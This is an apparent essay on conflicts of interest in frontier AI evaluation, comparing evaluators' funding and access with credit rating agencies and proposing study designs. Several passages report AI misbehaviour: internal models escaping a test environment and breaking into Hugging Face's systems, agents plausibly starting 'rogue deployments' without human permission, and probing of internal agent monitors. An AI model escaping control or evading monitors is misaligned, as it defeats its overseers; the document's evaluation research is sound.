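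The last two studies overlap slightly with the newer business, but they probably include few private ratings, because they cover public companies and Egan-Jones usually gives private reports only to clients.

The findings on speed still accurately describe Egan-Jones's subscription ratings in those years. Xia's result also holds up fairly well, because S&P could worry about a rival's lower grade even if that rival had its own biases. Strobl and Xia's result is more vulnerable, as is Badoer and colleagues' finding that S&P overrates companies that bring it more revenue, because any favoritism by Egan-Jones that varied with the same company traits would distort both. That favoritism would have had to come from subscribers, because the private business mostly came later.

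Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones was less accurate than S&P, which is a separate problem from a lack of neutrality. A neutral benchmark rater can still make many mistakes, and those mistakes make it harder to detect a small payer effect.

Researchers using recent Egan-Jones data should separate its subscription ratings from those that a client requested. If they treat both as investor-paid, they could end up comparing S&P's ratings for paying clients with Egan-Jones's ratings for paying clients. A small gap might then mean only that both agencies were equally generous.

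## How AI evaluators are supported, and where they resemble rating agencies

Outside evaluators assess frontier models, the most capable AI models, in roughly the way rating agencies assess borrowers. They test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it tends to deceive its users. Egan-Jones became hard to classify once it took orders from clients as well as subscriptions. AI evaluators are often harder to classify, because much of what developers give them is computing or access rather than money.

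### What an evaluator does

Before a release, the developer usually lets the evaluator query the model over the internet for a few days or weeks. The evaluator gives the model tasks, scores the results and judges how dangerous the model might be. The developer often summarizes the findings in its system card, a document it publishes with the model. Some evaluators also publish their own reports.

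Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what a full report should contain. It should describe which risks the auditor examined and which it left out, give the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommend fixes. It should also state the level of assurance, meaning how sure the auditor can be given what it was able to check. Most current reporting is much thinner. System cards often leave out the methods and sometimes don't name the evaluator. (Several of the paper's many contributors work for evaluators, which would benefit from more demand for audits.)

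The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit, is one of the fuller examples. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and gave it private information about how staff used and monitored such models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

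### Money, computing and access

METR gets most of its money from foundations and individuals. The UK AI Security Institute also donates, and a contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its funding. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Barnes, its founder, described an earlier policy that allowed donations from these employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and the donations stayed below half of METR's funding. But developers give METR large amounts of free use of their models, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

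SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues put the British institute's budget at £66 million a year and say CAISI has substantially less.

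It is harder to trace the funding of Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Irregular, a security firm. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers, but this doesn't show how much of either firm's income comes from the companies it tests.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Computing from developers | Private access from developers |
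|---|---|---|---|
| METR | donations | yes | yes |
| SecureBio | varies by assessment | unclear | yes |
| Apollo Research | unclear | yes, at OpenAI | yes |
| Irregular | unclear | unclear | yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | unclear | yes |
| CAISI | US government | unclear | yes |

Every evaluator in the table, including the two that governments fund, depends on developers for access. If "independent" means receiving no money, computing power or privileged access from the developer, none of them is independent when it tests an unreleased model.

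Free computing from developers can also make up a large share of an evaluator's resources without appearing as income in its accounts. For example, an evaluator that raises $2 million a year from donors and uses free model time that would otherwise cost it $1 million gets a third of its resources from developers. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, treat free computing credits differently from grants because an evaluator controls grant money for as long as the grant lasts, while a company can withdraw its credits.

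Unpaid evaluations can still differ in how much control the developer had. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports, and METR took no payment for any of them. It did 12 in partnership with the developer, which could have refused access. It did the other three, all on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involved, and the developers had no say over them.

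The prospect of money can also influence an evaluator. Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, is one of OpenAI's outside assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a much stronger reason to please the developer than a fee would give it. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it wasn't hoping for one, but a list of past payments would not show this kind of incentive.

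### Dependence on developers' goodwill

Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators may soften their criticism because developers decide who tests the next model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, similarly argue that developers control the terms whether or not they pay. Both papers reason from incentives rather than from a measured difference between the reports of dependent and independent evaluators.

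METR gives more direct evidence about itself in its report on the four companies, where it says that its need for good working relationships affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It let companies withdraw without an announcement, set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its conclusions.

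Leaving out a weak claim is good practice if an evaluator does it consistently. But METR might have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company, and its account doesn't show whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions. Its openness makes it look worse than evaluators that face the same pressure and don't discuss it, so such admissions are a poor way to rank evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. Insurers could pay, as could business customers in high-stakes industries. A regulator could distribute money from a central pool, or the industry could pay a levy to an independent body. They don't recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. Under a proposal published in Tech Policy Press, developers would pool their money in a common fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, their own association.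 This would stop a company from cutting one evaluator's fee after a bad report, although the association might still prefer evaluators its members find easy to work with.

Developers would still control access to their models under any of these schemes. If an insurer paid METR to examine an unreleased model, the developer could refuse to provide it. The payer might also be biased, as some of Egan-Jones's subscribers were.

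### What the AEF-1 standard requires

Evaluators have tried to protect themselves by agreeing on minimum terms. Eight organizations, including METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its AEF-1 standard sets conditions for a credible assessment. The evaluator's pay must not depend on its findings. The evaluator must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and must control its methods and how it presents the results.

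AEF-1 also covers resources. Adan and colleagues summarize it as requiring, at a minimum, that evaluators can ask the model open-ended questions and have enough time and computing power to follow up on what they find. SecureBio's version of the terms lets developers ask it to remove confidential business information but gives them no authority to hide poor performance. SecureBio discloses when a redaction materially affects a conclusion.

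The rule on pay addresses only the crudest kind of pressure. An evaluator that receives a fixed fee, or no fee, can still expect not to be invited back if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Disclosure at least gives outsiders the information they need to look for a pattern.

### Evaluators working inside developers

In 2026, a few evaluators began working inside developers' offices, an arrangement called an embedded assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first to March. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research sent staff to OpenAI for six days to investigate how internal OpenAI models had escaped a test environment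 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The visiting staff couldn't query the model involved.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

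Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot for which Transluce takes no payment but relies on OpenAI for computing and access. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can report which requests OpenAI turned down and how this affected its conclusions, and it will give an unredacted version of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

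Critics say these terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, far longer than METR's earlier visits.

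Working inside a company gives an evaluator better information and more to lose, much as S&P's private meetings with issuers do. It can also leave readers with less evidence to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions were important. But without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't judge whether a tougher evaluator would have concluded something worse.

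### New demand for auditors

Until recently, developers chose whether and when to invite evaluators. Starting in 2028, an Illinois law of July 2026, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. It also requires them to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues note that the testing requirement depends on whether a company can find qualified evaluators, and they estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate models full-time.

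An American deadline comes much sooner. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will be choosing auditors before those standards are settled. The agreement carries out the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as part of the same commitments.

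These requirements could change who pays, as regulation may have done for credit ratings. A developer that must have an audit will pay for one, and evaluators that refuse developers' money will have to compete with firms that accept it. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has already worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up a full-service evaluation practice. California's SB 813 creates an official designation for independent evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

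### Who chooses the assessor

Research on rating inflation starts from the fact that issuers choose their rating agencies, although large American companies can seldom avoid Moody's and S&P. AI developers have more freedom, because outside the new requirements they can choose a sympathetic evaluator, limit what it examines, or go without one.

A developer may even be able to withdraw after seeing where an assessment is heading. Suppose ten developers agree to an honest assessment and three get alarming results. If two of those three withdraw silently, the public sees one alarming result in eight instead of three in ten, even though the evaluator softened none of its findings. Four companies appear in METR's report, but because METR allowed silent withdrawals, readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

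This premise therefore holds better for AI evaluations than for credit ratings, at least before release. Once a model is public, anyone can test it without an invitation, as METR did with DeepSeek's models. The American agreement now requires a company to hire an auditor, but the company still chooses which one.

### What a lost client costs

One issuer's fee is a tiny part of S&P's revenue, but AI evaluators have far fewer developers to work with. METR names five past partners. If each accounted for an equal share of its work, losing one would reduce that work by 20%. By comparison, the SEC bars a registered rating agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under a 10% limit, because there are so few frontier developers.

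An unpaid evaluator could lose access to the models it exists to study, which could matter more to its staff than a fee would. But METR's donors support it because they want to know about dangers, so a reputation for leniency toward developers could reduce its funding. A shortage of auditors may also help evaluators, because a developer that must by law be audited can't so easily dismiss an auditor over a harsh report when few others can do the work.

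Repeat business gives AI evaluators at least as strong a reason to be lenient as it gives rating agencies, but the size of the effect is unknown. Researchers have compared the ratings that agencies give to clients who bring in more money with those they give to clients who bring in less. Nobody has published a similar comparison for AI evaluators, and confidential contracts would make one difficult.

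### Findings without a common scale

S&P and Egan-Jones grade companies with nearly the same letters, so a researcher can subtract one grade from the other. AI evaluations mostly lack a shared scale like this. Brundage and colleagues describe evaluators who use different threat models and scoring rules, and who often don't state what counts as passing. If one evaluator reports that a model solved 60% of its hacking tasks and another reports 35%, the second may just have written harder tasks.

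Even on a shared test, it is unclear which way a friendly evaluator would lean. A higher rating always helps an issuer, but a high score for hacking ability can both help a developer sell its model to security firms and suggest that the model is too dangerous to release. Leniency may show up more in the evaluator's wording or omissions than in its scores. For example, a report that covers only safe topics can mislead readers even if every sentence is accurate.

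Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels from 1 to 4 that measure how thoroughly the auditor checked, not how safe the company is, so they aren't a common scale for safety. An auditor could find serious problems in a level 3 audit but miss them in a less thorough level 1 audit.

### Whether two assessors see the same thing

Two agencies rating the same bond look at the same company, whose public accounts explain most of the grade, but two evaluators testing "the same model" may have different versions of it. One version may have safety filters that the other lacks, and the settings that control how long the model reasons may differ too. Brundage and colleagues report that when providers' systems are overloaded, they sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling the evaluator. SecureBio publishes the exact configuration it tested, which helps, but this can't make two different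 tests comparable after they have been run.

OpenAI's embedded assessors will each do a different job. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, while Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will help monitor training. Dividing the work covers more ground, but if one assessor's finding is lenient, there will probably be no rival's finding to compare it with.

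The British institute and CAISI have both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, which is the closest thing to two ratings of one bond. But governments fund both evaluators, so comparing them wouldn't reveal much about the effect of developers' money. METR also receives money from the British institute, which would complicate a comparison between those two. This premise holds only partly for ratings, because agencies differ in what they learn privately, and it seldom holds for AI evaluators now.

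### Whether the truth later shows

Defaults eventually test the accuracy of credit ratings, though slowly. No comparable test exists for an AI evaluator's judgment that a model poses little risk of catastrophe. If no catastrophe follows, the judgment may have been right, or it may have been wrong and the outcome lucky. There are also only a few frontier developers to learn from.

Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. A downgrade raises a company's borrowing costs, which can help cause the predicted default. A warning about an AI system tends to have the opposite effect, because the developer may fix the problem. An accurate warning can then look like a false alarm, and an evaluator whose warnings lead to the most repairs would score worst on a simple count of predictions that came true.

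Narrower findings are easier to check. If METR reports a vulnerability in Anthropic's monitoring system, Anthropic's engineers can reproduce it, and outsiders can repeat many ability tests once a model is public. Incidents also provide some evidence. A few months after METR judged that internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits METR's warning, but it can't show whether the warning was strong enough, because METR had assessed the agents in use in February and March, and developers had since built more capable ones.

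## Which of these tests could be run on AI evaluators

The studies of credit ratings rely on thousands of companies, a shared scale and decades of records. AI evaluators have none of these yet, but researchers could still adapt the designs. Some would work today on public models, while others depend on records that evaluators would have to start keeping now. In nearly all of the designs, any softening of an evaluator's judgments can be hard to detect, because a developer that supports an evaluator usually also gives it deeper access, which helps it find more problems.

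### Two evaluators testing the same model version

The simplest study would copy the comparison of S&P with Egan-Jones. A developer-supported evaluator and an independent one would assess the same version of a model, answer the same questions about it and grade each answer on the same scale, such as 1 for no concern to 5 for severe concern. The supported evaluator's grade would then be subtracted from the independent one's. If the independent evaluator gives a model's hacking ability a 4 and the supported one gives it a 3, the difference is 1. A positive average over many pairs of grades would suggest that the supported evaluator softens its grades.

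The researcher would need to know the exact version and settings that each evaluator tested, and how long each spent testing. Each evaluator would also have to submit its grades before seeing the other's, because evaluators who have discussed their results will tend to agree.

The comparison assumes that without the support, both evaluators would have given the same grades on average. Researchers could check part of this assumption by having both evaluators grade the same fifty transcripts from an old model whose developer supports neither of them. If the independent evaluator is 0.3 grades stricter on these transcripts, researchers can subtract 0.3 from the later differences. This would remove a difference in scale, which researchers couldn't do when comparing rating agencies.

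It wouldn't remove a difference in access. The most likely false result is therefore that support makes no difference, or even makes evaluators tougher.

A study like this could start now with publicly available models. It would seldom work on unreleased models, because developers choose the evaluators and often give each of them a different job.

### Separating payment from access

Suppose a model has ten serious problems. An evaluator with only public access finds four of them, and one with private access to the company's systems finds eight. Suppose also that evaluators who take the developer's money leave out a quarter of what they find. They would then report these numbers of problems:

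| | Public access | Private access |
|---|---|---|
| No money from the developer | 4 | 8 |
| Money from the developer | 3 | 6 |

Comparing paid and unpaid evaluators with the same access shows the effect of payment. Payment reduces the number of problems reported from four to three under public access, and from eight to six under private access. A researcher who instead compared a paid evaluator that had private access with an unpaid outsider would see six problems against four, and might wrongly conclude that payment makes evaluators tougher.

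With P as 1 for a paid evaluator and A as 1 for one with private access, the table becomes:

problems reported = 4 − 1 × P + 4 × A − 1 × (P × A)

The last term is included because an evaluator that finds more problems also has more to leave out. Estimating it requires data from all four cells. If a researcher had data only on evaluators with public access, payment would seem to make an evaluator leave out one problem, which is half the effect among evaluators with the most access.

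METR's visit to Anthropic suggests that private access reveals more, but the amount of access varies a lot among evaluators who have it. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators in the later investigation at OpenAI couldn't directly use the relevant infrastructure data and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A study would therefore need to measure access in more detail than "public" or "private". The four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose could help, since they partly reflect how much an auditor has to take the company's word for, but current practice reaches only the lowest level, so the scale would need finer steps.

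Here is roughly how today's assessments fill the cells:

| | Public access | Private access |
|---|---|---|
| No money from the developer | METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models | METR at Anthropic, Transluce at OpenAI |
| Money from the developer | almost empty | SecureBio, when a company covers the cost |

The lower left cell is almost empty because a company that pays for an assessment usually wants the results before release, so it has to provide private access. The private column is more promising because SecureBio charges for only some of its assessments, so a researcher could compare paid and unpaid reports from a single evaluator. There are few such reports, and SecureBio may charge the companies that differ most from the rest, but this is probably the best comparison available.

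Even a complete table would miss pressure that affects paid and unpaid evaluators equally. Unpaid evaluators with private access still need the developer's permission to keep it. If fear of losing access makes both groups report only six of every eight problems they find, and payment has no further effect, the comparison will correctly show no effect of payment. Readers may then wrongly conclude that the reports are candid.

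To measure that pressure, researchers need an evaluator with deep access that the developer can't withdraw. An independent evaluator of a closed model lacks such access by definition, but a law could provide it. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is common in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where American law gives inspectors access even if the company disliked their last report.

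Models with public weights offer a partial solution today. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and study or modify the model without permission. If a developer such as DeepSeek paid one evaluator to assess a published model and a foundation paid another, both could examine it equally deeply, and DeepSeek couldn't cut off either one's access. The study would reveal little about a company's internal monitoring or security, which outsiders can't examine by downloading the model.

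### How many findings a study would need

Suppose support lowers an evaluator's severity grades by 0.2 on average, as if it marked one finding in five a grade too low. S&P's ratings rose by about this fraction of a category after 1974. Differences between evaluators on a single finding will vary much more than that. If they have a standard deviation of 1 grade, the number of independent pairs of grades that a study needs is:

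(1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² ÷ 0.2² = 196

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

It may seem easy to collect 196 pairs, because a single assessment contains many findings. Twenty models with ten findings each would give 200. But findings about the same model aren't independent. If the supported evaluator had too little time with a model, or tested a version with extra safety filters, all ten of its grades would probably be off in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between the differences for one model, the 200 pairs are worth far fewer:

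200 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 200 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 36

A study of that size would have less than a one in four chance of detecting a softening of 0.2 grades per finding. It could reliably detect only a softening of about 0.46 grades. Collecting more findings per model would barely help, because even an unlimited number from twenty models would give only as much information as 40 independent pairs. To reliably detect a softening of 0.2 grades with ten findings per model, the study would need about 108 models. METR, one of the most active evaluators, lists 15 model evaluation reports in total.

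Even these figures are optimistic, because models from the same developer resemble each other and a study might include only one or two evaluators of each kind. Finding no softening among twenty models is therefore little reassurance unless the study also reports how large an effect it could have missed.

### When an evaluator's support changes

The test based on S&P's switch to charging issuers in 1974 could be run on AI evaluators if one of them began taking a developer's money. A second evaluator whose funding stayed the same would serve as the comparison, as Moody's did. Both would need to have assessed several of the same models before and after the first evaluator's funding changed, and the date of that change would have to be known.

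The test assumes that the two evaluators' grades would have moved together without the new money. But AI evaluators often rewrite their tests as models improve, and a new test may be harsher or milder than the one it replaces, which could shift grades even if the money had no effect. If an evaluator ran its old and new tests on the same model at each change, researchers could measure the difference.

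The most likely source of a false result is a contract that gives an evaluator money and access at the same time. Suppose an evaluator's average severity grade rises from 3.0 to 3.2 after it signs such a contract, while the comparison evaluator's grade stays at 3.0. If the new access raised the grade by 0.5, then the money lowered it by 0.3, even though the overall rise makes the money appear to have made the evaluator tougher. The two effects are easier to separate if access and payment start at different times, for example if access begins in March and payment in September.

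New laws will supply some dates for before-and-after comparisons. Kalkar and colleagues list several, including the Illinois requirement for annual audits from 2028. That law will apply to all large frontier developers at once, so none of them can serve as a comparison group. Smaller developers could, though evaluators may treat them differently for other reasons. Evaluators also know the date in advance, so one that hopes to win audit work in 2028 may soften its reports in 2027. A study that counted 2027 as "before" would then understate the effect.

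No evaluator appears to have published enough comparable findings to study such a change yet, but this design could become the most useful of the five within a few years. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, which would give a researcher at least eight reports from each evaluator in two years.

### When a bad finding would cost the developer more

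Rating agencies seem to be more lenient when a client's money matters more to them, or when a downgrade would cost the client more. Researchers could look for both patterns among AI evaluators.

A developer's importance to an evaluator should include free computing as well as fees:

share = (developer's fees + value of its free computing) ÷ (evaluator's total income + value of all its free computing)

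A researcher who counted only fees would put every developer's share of METR's resources at zero. The researcher could also record how soon an evaluator's contract with a developer is due for renewal, since the evaluator has the most reason to please the developer just before then.

A bad finding costs a developer more when its model is close to a capability threshold. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that require costly safeguards, such as tighter security, once a model is dangerous enough. Suppose a developer adds these safeguards once a model scores 50% on a test of biological skills. A rise from 48% to 52% would then cost it far more than a rise from 28% to 32%, even if both rises matter equally for safety. Near the threshold, the developer would also clearly prefer the lower score, which isn't true of ability scores in general.

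The researcher would measure how often evaluators settle doubtful cases in the developer's favor, and check whether that rate rises more near a threshold for supported evaluators than for independent ones. This requires the raw transcripts, the evaluators' scoring decisions and the thresholds. The test assumes that only the developer's interests would change the gap between the two groups' rates near a threshold.

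Private access could easily break that assumption. A supported evaluator might learn from the developer that the model had seen some of the test questions in training, and correctly lower its score from 52% to 48%. An independent evaluator wouldn't know this and would leave the score at 52%. The supported evaluator would seem to be protecting its client, though it was only better informed. Evaluators look hardest at models near a threshold, so these corrections would be most common where the researcher was looking for softening.

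The threshold version could be tried on a small scale now, although many frameworks describe their thresholds in words instead of scores. The version based on money can't be tried yet, because outsiders rarely see the contracts. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. India's disclosure rule for rating agencies made the study of consulting clients possible, and a similar rule for AI evaluators could allow the same kind of study.

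### When an independent evaluator arrives

S&P's ratings became more responsive to risk when Egan-Jones began covering the same companies. The equivalent test for AI would check whether a developer-supported evaluator reports more severe findings about a developer after an independent evaluator starts testing that developer's models. A researcher would need the dates when independent testing began at several developers, and the supported evaluator's reports from before and after each date.

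The timing of the independent evaluator's entry must be unrelated to what the supported evaluator was about to find anyway. That is hard to believe, because independent evaluators are likely to start evaluating a developer after an incident, when the supported evaluator is looking harder too. Both would then report more problems, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the independent evaluator had made the supported one more honest.

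There may also be few real arrivals of independent evaluators to study. Anyone can test a public model, so supported evaluators already know that someone may contradict them after release. That threat is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, but evaluators often can't publish findings about those. Independent evaluators may also avoid some developers. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. If independent evaluators test only models from developers that tolerate criticism, the results won't apply to other developers.

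Existing data are therefore unlikely to support this design, but a planned program could. A foundation could randomly pick half of the coming year's releases for independent testing and announce its picks in advance. If supported evaluators wrote harsher reports on those models, the prospect of a second opinion would be the obvious reason. Connecticut may offer something similar without random selection. Kalkar and colleagues report that under a May 2026 law, the state can select up to five organizations to assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards, so a developer wouldn't choose when these organizations arrived.

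### Incidents and retests in place of defaults

Serious incidents are the closest AI equivalent to defaults, but they are too rare to use for comparing evaluators. Suppose 10% of the models that independent evaluators call low-risk later have a serious incident, compared with 20% of those that supported evaluators call low-risk. Detecting even this large a difference would take about 200 models in each group.

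Incidents also depend on how many people use a model and how closely anyone watches it. Supported evaluators mostly test the most capable and popular models, which would have more incidents even if every report were equally honest. This would bias the test toward finding that supported evaluators softened their reports, even if they hadn't.

Stronger retesting is a better substitute. A year after the original assessments, a new team could test the same version of the model with better tools and more time, without knowing who had assessed it before or who had paid. Suppose the team confirms 20 problems, of which the independent evaluator had reported 14 and the supported evaluator 12. The supported evaluator reported fewer, but it may have failed to find the others rather than left them out. Its drafts could help show which happened. If its draft listed 15 of the problems and its published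 report only 12, it had found three that it didn't publish.

This design assumes that the new team is equally good at finding what each evaluator missed. If it uses the independent evaluator's methods, it will tend to confirm that evaluator's findings and overlook the other's. A regular retest would also create a problem, because AI evaluators who knew which hacking tasks it would include might concentrate on those and neglect everything else. *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (Manns, 2013) describes a similar problem in credit ratings, where any standard for judging agencies may lead them to copy each other and to shape their methods around the standard.

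Retests are feasible now for models with public weights, because the tested version stays available. For other models, the developer would have to preserve the tested version and give the retesting team access to it, and it could refuse in precisely the cases where it expected embarrassing results.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

None of these designs deals well with the fact that developers choose their evaluators. Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would, and researchers have tried random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

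Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant itself chooses and pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. For 233 of them, chosen at random, they changed the rules in 2009 and 2010:

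- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors.

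The plants' own auditors were very unreliable. They reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported that a plant met the limit in 29% of readings. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants under the new rules also later polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

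Nine audit firms in 2009 and 15 in 2010 worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the experiment. An AI study could use the same check if some evaluators were paid by developers for one assessment and by a foundation for another.

The experiment is strong evidence that the changes worked as a package, but it can't show how much of the effect came from changing who paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected some changes to fail alone. For example, paying auditors from a central pool wouldn't stop plants from choosing lenient ones.

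The new rules also raised the fee to 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000, less than a proper audit usually cost, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford the measurements. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, so the bonuses probably helped too. That evidence is weaker, because all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time.

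More checking without the other changes seems to have achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by Duflo and colleagues for the project's funder, describes a parallel test that raised the number of government inspections per plant from roughly two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but any fall in pollution was too small to distinguish from chance in the preliminary results.

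### What an AI version could look like

A sample of 473 plants was too small to separate the effects of four changes, so a few dozen AI models would certainly be too few. An AI experiment should therefore change only who pays the evaluators, and give every evaluator the same fee, access and chance of a retest.

The study should also vary the payer within each model. Suppose each of 20 models is assessed on ten topics, such as hacking or deception. A lottery assigns five topics to evaluators paid by the developer and five to evaluators paid from a common fund, and a retest measures how far off each grade was. Anything that makes a whole model hard to grade affects both groups alike, so it cancels out when they are compared. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 grade and a correlation of 0.5 within a model, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is about 0.28 grades, which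 is well below 0.46 but still too large to detect an effect of 0.2.

The common fund proposed in Tech Policy Press could pay for half of the topics. Developers would have to give up choosing who assesses what. They could fairly object that evaluators specialize, so a lottery might send a biology test to a team that specializes in hacking, and that they may want to vet anyone who sees their unreleased models. A lottery among qualified, vetted teams would meet both objections, but many topics may have only one or two such teams.

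Researchers could also check, without random assignment, whether AI evaluators' scores bunch just below capability thresholds, as pollution readings did just under Gujarat's limit. Bunching alone wouldn't prove that evaluators had softened their scores, because a developer might deliberately keep a model under the threshold, just as a plant might clean up only as much as the law requires. Repeated readings ruled out that explanation in Gujarat, and an AI study would need retests to do the same.

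### The American plan to assign rating agencies

The United States came close to assigning rating agencies to issuers of structured products such as mortgage bonds. In May 2010 the Senate passed a plan, often called the Franken amendment, whose text appears in the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011). An issuer would have had to ask a new board, with investors holding most of the seats, to pick the agency for its first rating. The board would have had to consider a lottery or a rotation and disregard the issuer's preferences, and it could have given more work to agencies that had performed well.

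The final Dodd-Frank Act was less definite. It required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system by rule, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" (U.S. Code, 2010). According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 study compared assignment with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable. The SEC then decided not to write a rule on random assignment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). The SEC's web page *Implementing the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, last updated in February 2026, lists the study but no such rule.

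Issuers could still have bought extra ratings, and the SEC's staff warned that they might keep shopping for these, which would have undone some of the benefit. Manns is more concerned with how hard it would have been to judge which agencies performed well enough to deserve more work. The market was also very concentrated. The SEC estimated in 2011 that the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding ratings on structured products, so a lottery would have had to keep assigning work to the same few firms or give a lot of it to much less experienced ones.

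The plan would have tested the effect of choosing the rater more than the effect of paying it, because issuers would still have paid the fee. Researchers could have compared each bond's assigned rating with any extra rating its issuer bought. But issuers would have been most likely to buy another rating when the assigned one disappointed them, which would have exaggerated the difference.

A lottery for AI evaluators would have the same loophole. A developer that disliked its assigned evaluator's report could commission a friendlier one and publicize that instead. Publishing every assigned report would limit the damage and stop developers from withdrawing silently when an assessment goes badly.

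### What evaluators would have to record now

A before-and-after study needs good records from before the change, which evaluators can't reconstruct later. The "before" period may end soon for some evaluators, since the American audit deadline is 31 December 2026.

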